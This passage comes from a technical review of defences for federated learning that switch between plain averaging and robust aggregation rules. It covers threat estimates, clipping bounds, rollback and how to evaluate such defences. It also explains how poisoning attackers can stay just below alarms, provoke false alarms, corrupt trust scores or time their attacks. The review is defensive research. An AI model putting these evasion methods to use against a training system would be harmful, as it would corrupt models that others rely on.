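|---|---|---|---|---|
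| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%. ARC takes little compute, with a running time that grows as O(nd + n log n), but it shortens updates whether or not anyone attacks. With 100 clients and f = 10, it shortens the 18 longest updates each round. In a round without attackers, these all come from honest clients, possibly those with the most unusual data.

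### Grading the filter's sensitivity

Hu and colleagues adjust the filter and keep the aggregation rule fixed. Their system, FAROS, is a defence against backdoors. Before comparing updates, the server raises the size of every coordinate to a power φ and keeps its sign. At φ = 2, coordinates of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three times. The power depends on D, the variance of cosine distances described earlier:

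φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · e^(−kD)

A small D keeps φ close to its maximum, which exaggerates small differences between updates. A large D brings φ close to 1, so the server is less likely to reject honest clients with unusual data. The server then finds a core group of clients that agree most with the rest, keeps the m updates closest in direction to the centre of that group, and averages them.

The constant k has to suit the scale of D, which is usually small. If half the distances are 0.2 and half are 0.4, D is only 0.01. With k = 1, e^(−kD) is 0.99 and the filter hardly adapts, while k = 100 lowers it to 0.37.

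In one test on CIFAR-10, attackers attached a backdoor to rare inputs and kept their models close to the old global model. The backdoor succeeded 63.7% of the time against plain averaging, 5.1% against Scope, an earlier defence with a fixed power, and 2.7% against FAROS. The paper's text gives 4.67% instead of 2.7%, and several other numbers also differ between its text and tables.

When Hu and colleagues added only the adaptive power to Scope, backdoor success rose from 6.0% to 8.2%. Adding only the core group gave 6.9%, and adding both gave 4.4% (5.4% in the paper's text). Scope alone gave 5.1% in one experiment and 6.0% in the other, so the improvement from adding both could be partly chance.

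FAROS also has the weakness of an unclipped mean, because its filter compares the directions of updates but its final step averages the chosen ones at their original lengths. If it keeps ten updates and one points in an ordinary direction but is 50 times too long, the model moves 5.9 times as far as it should. To prevent this, FAROS would need to clip the updates before averaging them.

### When to mix and when to switch

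Mixing is most useful when the server is unsure whether a round is under attack and the possible damage is limited. Let p be the probability of an attack, B the distance by which the attack moves the plain mean, and C the distance between the robust result and the plain mean in a clean round. If the robust rule is exactly right under attack, the weight on the mean that gives the smallest expected squared error is

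w = (1 − p)C² / (pB² + (1 − p)C²)

At p = 40%, the best weight for the mean is 60% if B equals C but only 1.5% if B is ten times C, and it approaches zero as B grows. SecureFed-AI's formula uses only R, so it gives the mean the same weight in all these cases.

When B equals C and p is 40%, the best mixture has an expected squared error of 0.24C², compared with 0.40C² for the better single rule. At p = 1%, the mixture's error is only 1% lower, so a server with a confident and accurate detector gains almost nothing by mixing. The advantage also depends on measuring harm by squared error. If harm is proportional to distance, one of the two pure rules is always at least as good as any mixture.

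Switching is better than mixing when the robust rule takes a lot of computation, because a mixture must compute every rule with a positive weight. It is also better when client data differ widely. Chen and colleagues measured a 17.1-point loss for a trimmed mean on such data. If the loss is proportional to the weight, a mixture with 62% of its weight on the trimmed mean would lose about 10.6 points without an attack. A switch with false alarms in 5% of clean rounds would lose about 0.9 points.

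A server can mix plain averaging with a robust rule only in uncertain rounds. Based on SecureFed-AI's typical scores for four clients, it could use only plain averaging when the score R is at most 0.23, only the robust rule when R is at least 0.40, and shift the weight evenly from one to the other in between. It would still have to clip the updates, because an attacker's update with an ordinary score would otherwise enter the plain mean at full weight.

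## How attackers can exploit the switch

When a server switches aggregation rules according to a threat estimate, an attacker can manipulate the estimate instead of having to defeat a fixed rule such as the median. Lowering the estimate keeps the server averaging, while raising it makes the server abandon averaging in rounds when the plain average would have been better. Attackers can also corrupt the records used to compute the estimate, or do lasting damage before the server detects the attack.

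### Staying below the alarm

If an attacker's update stays within the alarm limits, the server averages it at full weight. Updates that imitate the normal length, as in the test by Haque and colleagues, pass any check on length. Several equally large updates can also evade a threshold based on the mean and standard deviation, because together they raise it. Yue and colleagues designed an attack against a server that tries several rules and keeps the best result. When 30% to 50% of clients were attackers, it lowered accuracy by up to 5 to 15 points more than other attacks.

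No single round in the server's logs has to look suspicious, but a series of rounds can. The same few clients score just below the threshold again and again, and the robust result differs from the plain average in the same direction each time. A cumulative-sum test adds up such small excesses. If zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the score in round t exceeds its usual level, the server keeps a running total

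Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises the alarm when the total exceeds 5. Suppose an attack raises the score by one standard deviation. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off in only about 2% of the attacked rounds, while the running total takes about ten rounds to reach its limit. Without an attack, it gives a false alarm about once in 900 rounds, if scores are independent and normally distributed. The usual level has to come from an earlier period that was probably clean, and gradual drift in honest data would set off this alarm too.

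### A length limit that stays on

The harm done in those ten rounds depends on how long the attackers' updates are. Suppose the server clips updates to a maximum length c before averaging. Each attacker among n clients then adds at most c/n to the average, and m attackers add at most mc/n. Over r missed rounds, they shift the model by at most

r · m · c / n

If five of 100 clients are attackers and updates are clipped to a maximum length of c = 1, the attackers can shift the model by a total of up to 1 over 20 rounds in which the defence misses the attack. That equals the length of one full-sized update. Without clipping, they could shift the model by 50 in a single round by sending five updates of length 1,000.

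The bound holds only if clients' weights are equal or at least capped. Plain averaging usually weights clients by the amount of data they report, so an attacker who claims to hold half of all the data would get half the weight. The bound also covers only what attackers add directly. Honest clients train on the shifted model in the next round, and their updates may reduce the shift or increase it. Even a small shift in the parameters can contain a backdoor.

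Clipping slows an attack but doesn't stop it. Let r be the number of attacked rounds that the alarm misses. If the alarm catches 96% of 500 attacked rounds, r is 20. If the attackers never set it off, r is 500 and the bound rises to 25. But a server that clips only after an alarm puts no limit on the attack in the rounds the alarm misses. This is a reason to clip in every round, even if the server also switches aggregation rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that clipping did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

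Clipping also helps when attackers happen to be the majority in a round. No robust rule has a guarantee in that case, so switching to one doesn't help, even if the alarm was correct. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) clips the difference between a client's gradients on the new model and on the previous one, which limits the damage from such rounds. According to *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), earlier methods that tolerate attacker-majority rounds need large batches or full gradients, which makes them inefficient for deep learning.

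The limit c should fall as training progresses. If honest updates shrink from length 1 to 0.1 and c stays at 1, the five attackers can add 0.05 per round, while the 95 honest clients together add at most 0.095. One solution is to set c to about twice the median length in recent rounds. As long as attackers are a minority, they cannot push that median above the range of honest lengths.

### Attackers who come and go

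*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each malicious client decides in every round whether to poison its update or send an honest one, so some rounds contain no attack and in others all the malicious clients attack. CustodianFL kept its accuracy against clients that attacked only in some rounds, but those rounds were chosen at random. Maric and Abbas warn that attackers may instead wait for rounds with few participants, when each attacker has more influence.

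Alarms in the logs would then cluster in small rounds, or in rounds when particular clients take part. Participation counts can also reveal attackers. If the server draws each client in 10% of rounds, an honest client takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds, with a standard deviation of 6.7. A client that takes part in 100 is far outside the normal range, although if clients choose when to connect, it may only have a better connection. Maric and Abbas recommend limiting the weight of clients that take part unusually often and trimming more values in small rounds.

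*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows theoretically that intermittent attackers can also defeat momentum, if the set of malicious clients changes in only about √T of T rounds. Momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, is the usual remedy for attackers who hide a small bias within the natural noise of honest updates. Without it, a server that uses only the current round's computations may never converge, even with a robust rule. Averaging reduces the noise, and therefore the bias that attackers can hide in it. But when the malicious clients change, a client that has become honest continues to send an average containing its earlier poisoned gradients.

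Their method, DynaBRO, reduces the noise within a single round:

1. The server draws a whole number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
2. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients on the current model, using different data samples.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the clients' single gradients, giving g₀. It does the same with each client's average over half of its gradients, giving a, and over all of them, giving b.
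4. The server updates the model with g₀ + 2ᴶ(b − a). If J is above a set maximum, or b and a differ by more than honest noise can explain, it uses g₀ alone.

A large J is rare, but the multiplier 2ᴶ makes up for this, so the result matches, on average, what the robust rule would return for the largest batch allowed. In a run of 1,000 rounds, that batch has 512 gradients, while each client computes an average of about nine per round.

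DynaBRO's guarantee limits the average squared gradient over the run. Leaving out logarithms and treating the smoothness of the problem and its starting point as constants, the limit is of the order of

V · √(γ/T) + V² · γ · D/T

where V is the largest possible noise in an honest gradient, γ depends on the robust rule and the number of clients, and D is the number of disrupted rounds. The first term is nearly the best known rate for attackers who never change identity. The second doesn't slow convergence as long as D is at most about √T, which is 100 of 10,000 rounds, or 1%. For a million rounds it is only 0.1%.

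In DynaBRO's theorem, D counts only rounds in which a client turns malicious or honest partway through its computations. Different clients can be malicious in each round without increasing D, because DynaBRO uses nothing from earlier rounds. But the theorem assumes that all clients draw from the same data distribution, that attackers are always fewer than half, and that the server uses a robust rule every time, so it does not cover a server that sometimes uses plain averaging.

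In a test on handwritten digits with 17 clients, eight of them attackers, Dorfman and colleagues chose new attackers at regular intervals. Momentum over about 100 rounds failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, but momentum over about ten rounds still worked when they changed every 20. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable at every interval. But in one CIFAR-10 test with few attackers per round, the shorter momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO. The experiments left out the check in step 4, which protects against changes within a round.

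### False alarms on purpose

An attacker can also send an update just to set off the alarm. The robust rule may discard that update, but it does harm by discarding honest updates too. In the earlier example, three honest clients send +1 and two send −1, so the mean is 0.2. If an attacker also sends 50, a length-based alarm makes the server return the median, which is 1. Clipping every update to length 1 and averaging would give 0.33, which is much closer to the honest mean.

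The server should compute the threat estimate after clipping, because otherwise attackers can trigger the alarm at will with long updates that clipping would make mostly harmless. In the logs, provoked alarms appear as rounds in which the clipped average does as well on validation data as the robust result, while the robust rule repeatedly excludes the same honest clients. Overall accuracy may hardly change if these clients are few, so the operator should also measure accuracy for each group of clients where possible.

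Some robust rules make the problem worse. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that RFA, which is based on the geometric median, gives less weight to honest but distant clients whenever an attack skews the distribution of updates. The paper's own method, FedTether, gives full weight to every update within a certain distance of the median. If all updates are that close, the result is exactly the plain average, so the method needs no separate alarm that attackers could set off. A version with an adaptive setting did no better than a fixed one, with accuracies of 0.728 and 0.724 under random noise and 0.600 for both under sign-flipping. The analysis covers only one attacker, and a coordinated group could move the median.

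Zhang and colleagues object to defences that always divide the updates into two clusters and keep the larger one, because these defences discard honest updates in rounds without attackers. Their server uses the distances between updates from a few clients known to be honest (at least two) to judge how far apart honest updates normally are. A company could run such clients itself, but their data would have to represent minority groups too.

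Alarms that clients can raise are even easier to abuse. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning through Moving Target Defense* (Ye, 2024) studies a network without a central server, where nodes warn one another about suspected attackers. In the published code, a node that receives a warning excludes the accused nodes and picks a new aggregation rule without checking the accusation. A malicious node could therefore get honest nodes excluded by accusing them. Each node should check a warning against the updates it has received before acting on it.

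### Corrupted references and trust scores

Many threat estimates compare updates with an earlier model or an average of past updates. If attackers have already influenced that reference, their later updates look more normal and honest updates look less normal. Yue and colleagues tested centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from a reference built from past rounds. The method failed completely in all three tasks against an attack that took the reference into account. Clipping based only on an update's length avoids this weakness because it measures distance from zero rather than from past updates.

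If the reference is corrupted, the logs may show most clients growing more distant from it while a few stay close. To guard against corruption, the server can also compare updates with an older saved model that passed its tests. A reference based on clean data held on the server is more independent, though it risks overfitting.

Trust scores have a similar weakness. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, describe attackers who behave honestly early in training to build up trust, then attack when the model is close to convergence. A common way to update a trust score T from the current round's score s is

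T ← βT + (1 − β)s

If a client with trust T = 1 starts scoring zero, its trust takes seven rounds to fall below a half with β = 0.9, and 69 with β = 0.99. The logs would show high trust alongside poor current scores. The server can respond by lowering trust quickly and raising it slowly. Trust should also never exempt a client from clipping or the current round's test, or raise its weight above normal. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) likewise concludes from its experiments that neither a client's history nor the current round's anomaly test is enough alone.

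Che and colleagues argue that late attacks succeed because all updates shrink as the model converges, which makes malicious ones harder to distinguish. In their test, where 20% of clients were attackers who swapped labels, MultiKrum worked for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. Secure-CHG therefore switches late in training to a detector that uses each client's loss on its own data, which should stay high for attackers. But clients report this loss themselves, so an attacker could report a false value.

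### Concealing and varying the rule

Attackers can do more damage if they know which rule the server will use. In *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), the server draws a robust rule at random each round, after the clients have sent their updates. Attackers may know the pool of rules but not which one will be drawn, so the server needs a secure source of random numbers. On handwritten digits, MixTailor came within 2% of the accuracy of a server given the attackers' identities. It is not designed to stop backdoors.

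In August 2024, Zhao and colleagues studied a server that also conceals the pool. They claim that this reduces the harm from its maximum to an average. The following example illustrates this claim, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Attack | Harm if the server uses rule A | Harm if it uses rule B | Average for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed against A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Designed against B | 1 | 7 | 4 |

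If the server always uses rule A and the attackers know it, the harm is 9. If the server picks A or B with equal probability and the attackers know the pool, they choose the attack designed against A, and the average harm is 6. If they don't know the pool and choose an attack at random, the average harm is 5.

The last step depends on attackers continuing to guess. Zhao and colleagues accept that attackers can identify a hidden fixed rule by trying different attacks. Attackers could use the same method to find the attack that does the most harm on average against a randomly drawn rule, because every client sees the new global model. In the example, harm would then return to 6, the same as when attackers know the pool. Drawing at random would still help, but most of the benefit of secrecy would be temporary.

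The convergence proof assumes that attackers make up less than half of the clients in every round and that the differences between clients' data are limited. Even then, the model only comes close to a solution, and the remaining error grows with those differences. The experiments used 200 clients, with 2.5% to 10% attackers and 20% of clients taking part in each round. A server that concealed its aggregation rules lost less accuracy to tailored attacks than servers whose rule or pool of rules was known to the attackers. It did better still when it favoured rules whose results agreed with an update trained on trusted data.

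Both pools contain only robust rules, so the model loses some accuracy in every round. A switching server can avoid this by using plain averaging in clean rounds and drawing a robust rule at random only after an alarm. It could also vary the alarm threshold slightly, so that attackers cannot tell exactly how much they can manipulate their updates without triggering it.

Ye compared switching randomly every round with switching only after detection, using ten nodes over ten training rounds. Switching every round generally gave better results when 10% of the nodes were attackers, but lost much of its benefit at 50% and 80%. Both methods helped little on handwritten digits. The comparison favoured random switching because the code allowed it from round 1, but switching after detection only from round 3. All nodes held similar data, and Ye did not test backdoors.

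Later work assumes that the attacker adapts. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) trains the server's policy in advance on a range of simulated attacks, including some that respond to the defence, so that the policy can adjust during real training. The designer has to choose this range, so protection is less certain against attacks outside it.

### Delayed return and random checks

Intermittent attackers can exploit a server that returns to averaging as soon as one round looks clean. The server can instead keep using the robust rule for h more rounds after each alarm. Suppose the alarm detects 70% of attacked rounds and an attack lasts 20 rounds. Without a delay, the server misses six of them on average. With a delay of at least 20 rounds, it misses only those before the first alarm, which is 0.43 on average.

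The delay also makes false alarms more harmful. If each clean round has a false-alarm rate α and the delay lasts h rounds, the share of clean rounds under the robust rule is 1 − (1 − α)^(h+1).

| Extra rounds after each alarm (h) | Clean rounds under the robust rule, α = 5% | Clean rounds under the robust rule, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 26% | 6% |
| 10 | 43% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 19% |

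If the robust rule is used in 43% of rounds and the accuracy loss is proportional to the number of rounds, a median that loses 2.1 points when used all the time would lose about 0.9. The trimmed mean that lost 17.1 points on very different client data would lose about 7.4. Attackers could also keep the robust rule on permanently by provoking one alarm every h + 1 rounds. A delay before switching back is therefore suitable only if the alarm is hard to provoke and the robust rule loses little accuracy. Varying the delay at random makes it harder for attackers to time their return, and regularly spaced alarms in the logs are a sign that they are trying to do so.

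The server can also use the robust rule in randomly chosen rounds, even when there is no alarm. If it does so in 10% of rounds, undetected attackers lose 10% of their opportunities, so the clipping bound falls by only a tenth. These rounds are more useful as checks, because the server can compare the robust result with the plain average and record the difference. If the robust rule takes little compute, the server can make this comparison in every round and still use the average.

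*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) analyses a game in which attacking and defending both have a cost. Defending while nobody attacks is not a stable outcome, because the server would save money by stopping, and an attack may then become worthwhile again. To deter attacks with random checks, the server has to commit in advance to defending a certain share of rounds. With the same kinds of payoff, an attacker who gains 10 against averaging and 2 against a robust rule, at a cost of 4, would give up only if the server used the robust rule in more than 75% of rounds. If attacking cost less than 2, no amount of checking would deter it.

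### Damage that outlasts the alarm

When the server switches to a robust rule, the model still contains any malicious updates the server averaged in before the alarm. Honest training may gradually remove the damage. If it removes 5% of the remaining shift per round, about half is gone after 14 rounds. But Yue and colleagues describe a published backdoor that attackers hide in parameters that honest updates barely change, so it may survive later training, and the alarm may be the only sign of it in the logs.

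The most direct remedy is to return to a model saved before the attack, but it is hard to know when the attack began. If each attacked round has an independent 30% chance of setting off the alarm, the server has to go back 13 rounds to have a 99% chance of removing all the damage. If the attackers were undetectable until they became careless, no fixed number of rounds is enough.

Rolling back also discards training from honest clients, so attackers can slow progress by provoking alarms. If the server went back 13 rounds after every alarm and an alarm went off every 20 rounds, it would keep only seven of every 20 rounds of training. It should roll back only on stronger evidence, such as several alarms in a row, a sharp fall in accuracy or a confirmed backdoor. Until then, it can continue training under the robust rule without releasing the suspect model.

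Saved models take up little space. 500 copies of a model with 1.66 million parameters, at four bytes each, need about 3.3 GB. Saving the updates of 100 clients in each round would need about 330 GB, and would keep private information that attackers might steal. But the saved updates would let the server repeat the affected rounds with a robust rule, or without the clients responsible. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) addresses how to identify those clients after an attack. The repeated rounds would still be approximate, because honest clients computed their updates from the poisoned model. Asking the clients to train again from the saved model avoids this error but takes more of their time, and the server first has to exclude the attackers or they can attack again.

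## Testing an adaptive defence

A switching server can fail by missing attacks or by using a robust rule when nobody is attacking. Final accuracy after a constant attack reveals only the first failure. A tester can measure both in a simulated federation, because the tester decides which clients attack in which rounds.

1. Tune the alarm threshold and all other settings on one set of runs, then fix them and report results only from new runs.
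2. Train with the switch, with plain averaging in every round, with each robust rule in every round, and with a perfect switch.
3. Repeat this with no attack, a constant attack, a sudden attack, an intermittent attack, and an attack during honest drift.
4. Vary the share of attackers and the heterogeneity of the clients' data.
5. Add an attacker who knows the detector, its threshold and the robust rules.
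6. Repeat everything over several random seeds, and log the threat estimate, the chosen rule and the true state of every round.

Mármol Campos and colleagues chose FedRDF's threshold by comparing four values, then reported the best value's scores from the same experiments, which biases the results in favour of the switch.

### What to compare the switch with

For most operators, the alternative to switching is plain averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared 14 federated-learning platforms and listed a robust rule for only three of them. A robust rule that runs in every round should be set to tolerate the number of attackers an operator would guess, not the true number. All methods also need the same client training, because a better optimiser could otherwise account for one method's whole lead.

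The perfect switch uses the tester's records to apply the robust rule in any round where a client sent a malicious update, and averaging in all other rounds. Its accuracy is an upper bound on what a detector could achieve only if the robust rule is better than averaging in attacked rounds. If averaging in every round beats the perfect switch, the attack does less harm than the robust rule, and a better detector would not help.

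Another useful baseline is a blind switch, which uses the robust rule as often as the tested alarm goes off, but in randomly chosen rounds. If the alarm goes off in 30% of rounds, the blind switch uses the robust rule in a random 30%. An alarm that does no better than this has not identified the rounds that needed protection. The comparison needs a schedule with both clean and attacked rounds, because under a constant attack it hardly matters which rounds the server protects.

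For each random seed, every method should start from the same model and use the same division of data, the same clients in each round and the same attacked rounds. If the standard deviation of final accuracy across seeds is one point, detecting a one-point difference between two methods with unmatched runs takes eight seeds, and detecting half a point takes 32, as in the earlier calculation for learned rules. Matching the runs usually reduces these numbers, because a lucky starting model then helps both methods.

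### Schedules, attackers and client data

| Schedule | Example in a run of 200 rounds | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | All clients are honest | False alarms |
| Constant attack | Attackers act in every round | A weak robust rule, or an alarm that misses attacks |
| Sudden onset | The attack starts at a random round between 80 and 120 and lasts 40 rounds | Slow switching, or no return to averaging |
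| Intermittent attack | Attackers act in a random 10% of rounds, or pause for ten rounds after each alarm | Returning to averaging too early |
| Honest drift | The data of 40% of clients change at round 100, with no attackers | Drift that sets off the alarm |
| Attack during drift | The same drift, with attackers from round 100 | Attackers hidden by drift, or honest clients shut out |

In a test, the server should draw its clients at random from a population that includes the attackers. Many studies instead put a fixed number of attackers in every round, which can imply a very large attack. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a server draws ten of 100 clients per round. To have at least four attackers in 99% of rounds, someone would have to control 71 of the 100 clients (an exact calculation gives 69). A particular attacker is also unlikely to act in many consecutive rounds, since its chance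 of being drawn five times in a row is one in 100,000.

Researchers usually vary heterogeneity by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter β. When β is small, most clients hold only a few classes, and when it is large, all of them hold similar mixes. Haque and colleagues used values of 0.1, 0.5 and 10, a reasonable range for other tests too. Tests should also include low shares of attackers, such as 1% and 5%, and a share high enough to break the robust rule.

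Two schedules without attackers and four with attackers, each of those four tested at four attacker shares, make 18 combinations. With three levels of heterogeneity, five methods and eight seeds, this comes to 2,160 training runs for a single type of attack. A tester with a large model could run the full set on a small model first, then repeat only the worst cases on the large one.

An attacker who knows the detector looks for the most harmful update that does not set off the alarm. The toy defence from the introduction raises the alarm when any update is more than 1 from the median. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.1. If the attacker sends −100, the server switches to the median and returns 1.0, an error of 0.1. If it sends 0, the update is exactly 1 from the median, so the server averages and returns 0.88, an error of 0.22. The undetected attack does more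 than twice as much harm, but a test that used only extreme updates would miss it. The tester should also try attackers who set off the alarm on purpose.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | Final accuracy of the whole defence when all clients are honest |
| Worst accuracy under attack | The lowest final accuracy across all attacks, and the lowest point after each attack begins |
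| Backdoor success | Share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, leaving out inputs for which that answer is correct |
| False-alarm rate | Clean rounds under a robust rule, divided by all clean rounds |
| Missed-attack rate | Attacked rounds under plain averaging, divided by all attacked rounds |
| Delay before switching | Rounds from the first malicious update to the first use of a robust rule |
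| Share of rounds under each rule | Rounds under that rule, divided by all rounds |
| Computing time | Detection and aggregation together, per round and for the whole run |
| Gap to the perfect switch | The perfect switch's accuracy minus the tested switch's, with the same seed |

A false-alarm rate per client would be misleading, because a switch affects the whole round. Khudier and colleagues report that SecureFed-AI's detector wrongly flags 4.4% of honest updates. If a server switched whenever it flagged any client, and the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm in 16% of clean rounds with four clients and 94% with 64. For a defence that mixes rules, the tester can measure the average weight on the robust rules instead of counting robust rounds.

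The average delay can also mislead, because runs in which the server never switches have no delay to include, so a poor detector may appear fast. The tester should report the share of such runs separately. The tester should also measure backdoor success throughout training, since Chen and colleagues found that attacks became much less stable under practical conditions. They therefore recommend reporting an attack's stability over time and its effect on ordinary accuracy alongside its final success rate.

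The gap to the perfect switch is easier to interpret as a share of the possible gain:

(A_switch − A_constant) / (A_perfect − A_constant)

A_constant is the accuracy of the better constant rule. The tester has to choose that rule once for the whole mix of schedules, because an operator who knew in advance which rule suited each run would not need a switch. If the perfect switch beats the constant rule by only a point or two, as on FEMNIST, this ratio will be very noisy, and the gap in points is more informative.

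### An invented example of a switch that got stuck

The numbers in this example are invented. A model trains for 100 rounds, with attackers active in rounds 21 to 40. The switch misses the attack in round 21, changes to Krum in round 22, and never returns to averaging. Detection takes 2 seconds per round, averaging takes 1 and Krum takes 8. The perfect switch needs no detection.

| | Always averaging | Always Krum | Tested switch | Perfect switch |
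|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78% | 81% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Attacked rounds missed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Clean rounds under Krum | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Total aggregation time | 100 s | 800 s | 853 s | 240 s |

The switch beat both constant rules in final accuracy and detected the attack within one round, but its false-alarm rate was 75%, it took longer than Krum alone, and it achieved only 30% of the possible gain in accuracy. Reporting only final accuracy would leave out these weaknesses. If the attack had continued to round 100, the same choices would have been correct in every round but one, so a test with a constant attack cannot reveal the false alarms.

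A run with no attack might not reveal the problem either, because the switch made no false alarms in the first 20 rounds and began making them only after it had used Krum. This could happen in practice if honest updates look more scattered when clients start from a model that Krum took from a single client. The tester should therefore calculate the false-alarm rate separately for the rounds before and after an attack.

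### What the published tests covered

The next table compares the tests of six adaptive defences from earlier sections. The no-attack column counts only runs with the complete defence switched on.

| System | Clients | Share of attackers | Attack schedule | No-attack run | Attacker knew the defence | Seeds or repeats | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex system | 5 | 40%, up to 50% | From round 2 on the Raspberry Pis, not stated for simulations | No, averaging only | Not stated | Not stated | None linked |
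| FedRDF | 100 | 0–50% | Every round | Yes | No | 5 folds for the switch, 5 runs for constant rules | None linked |
| CustodianFL | 10–100 | 10–40% | 10, 40, 70 or 100 rounds | Unclear | Yes, with a modified defence | Not stated | None linked |
| FedStrategist | 20 | 25% | Every round | No | One attack evaded one of three measurements | Not stated | Yes |
| TARS | 10 | 20% | "Dynamic", no timetable | No | Not stated | Spread reported, number of runs not stated | None linked |
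| SecureFed-AI | 4, up to 64 | 25% in the main test | Not stated | Yes | No, left to future work | 5 seeds | None linked |

None of the six papers compares its defence with a switch that always chooses correctly, so readers cannot tell how much of any shortfall comes from the detector and how much from the robust rule. Only two clearly report the complete defence's accuracy without an attack. Every test of a complete defence under attack had at least 10% attackers, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest is practical for data poisoning on large phone networks.

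CustodianFL has the most varied schedule and the only attackers described as adapting to the complete defence. But Han and colleagues changed the defence for those tests. The server compared clients with a reference that it estimated from the current round with MultiKrum, instead of with earlier models, which attackers can see. It also used all the model's parameters instead of one layer. The results therefore don't show how the standard version would cope with the same attackers. Han and colleagues also don't explain how the attackers chose their updates, and the work they cite on adaptive attacks is about reconstructing private data.

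Of the six systems, only the Essex one was tested with attacks and drift together. Alhelou and colleagues report that it beat defences against a single threat by 5% to 6%, yet they also say it performed about as well as Krum, and they give no scores for the single-threat defences. They report a test with 50% attackers, but half of five clients is not a whole number, so they must have rounded or used a different number of clients.

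Only Haque and colleagues published their code and raw logs, so FedStrategist is the easiest of the six to retest. Someone could add a run with no attackers and repeat the experiments with several random seeds without rebuilding the system.

### ByzFL and other benchmarks

A tester can build much of this procedure on ByzFL, an open-source Python library that González and colleagues released in May 2025. It has ten robust aggregation rules, four methods for processing updates before aggregation (such as bucketing and ARC), and tools for dividing data with different degrees of heterogeneity. One configuration file sets up the whole experiment. The published sample trains ten honest clients with one to four attackers for 800 steps, over three seeds.

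ByzFL's attacks include sign-flipping, label-flipping and two attacks of adjustable strength. In the optimised versions of those two, the attacker tries a range of strengths on the current honest updates and keeps the one that moves the aggregated result furthest from the honest mean. A tester could run this search against the whole adaptive defence, including its detector. The attacker would then find the strength that does the most harm given the detector's response, which is often just below the detection threshold. Each trial must leave the detector's memory unchanged, or the search would alter later threat estimates. The search also covers only one round at a time, so it cannot find strategies such as behaving well for 50 rounds to build up trust.

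ByzFL's main score is poorly suited to a defence that switches aggregation strategy. For each attack, the library records the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, then reports the lowest of these values across attacks. Suppose a model reaches 85% accuracy before an attack begins at round 100, then falls to 10% because the defence misses the attack. The score for that attack is still 85%. Final accuracy and the lowest accuracy after the attack begins are better measures.

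To test switching, a user of ByzFL would have to add

- a timetable that turns attackers on and off by round
- clients whose data drift
- backdoors with a separate set of triggered test inputs
- a log of the threat estimate and the rule used in each round
- the perfect switch and the blind switch.

The sample configuration also needs a run with zero attackers, in which the robust rules keep the tolerance they would have in use.

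González and colleagues describe the Blades benchmark (2024) as the closest to ByzFL, but say it was not designed for others to extend. Chen and colleagues' framework, TFLlib, handles images, text and tables, and simulates random client selection, slow devices and dropped connections. Their study uses only plain averaging, so it can help estimate the harm from a missed attack but not the benefit of switching. The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests defences against both poisoned data and tampered updates, which most earlier studies evaluated separately. A defence that switches rules needs both tests, because a robust rule that helps against tampering can be worse than averaging when attackers only change labels.

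### Studies of flawed evaluation

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveys 50 papers on defences and identifies six common pitfalls in how researchers test them. These concern the dataset, how it is divided among clients, the type of federation, the training algorithm, the attack and the measure of success. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% used simple attacks such as label-flipping. Khan and colleagues retested three representative defences and found that these pitfalls led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

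Chen and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about attacks, arguing that idealised tests often overstate the danger. Several attacks that looked consistently strong in such tests lost their effect under practical conditions, or visibly damaged ordinary accuracy. By default, Khan and colleagues let attackers see every honest client's update, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical because the attackers would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline for their own updates.

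A tester can use an all-knowing attacker to get a cautious estimate of the worst case, and a more limited attacker to get a better estimate of the average harm. The operator needs the second estimate to decide whether switching is worthwhile.
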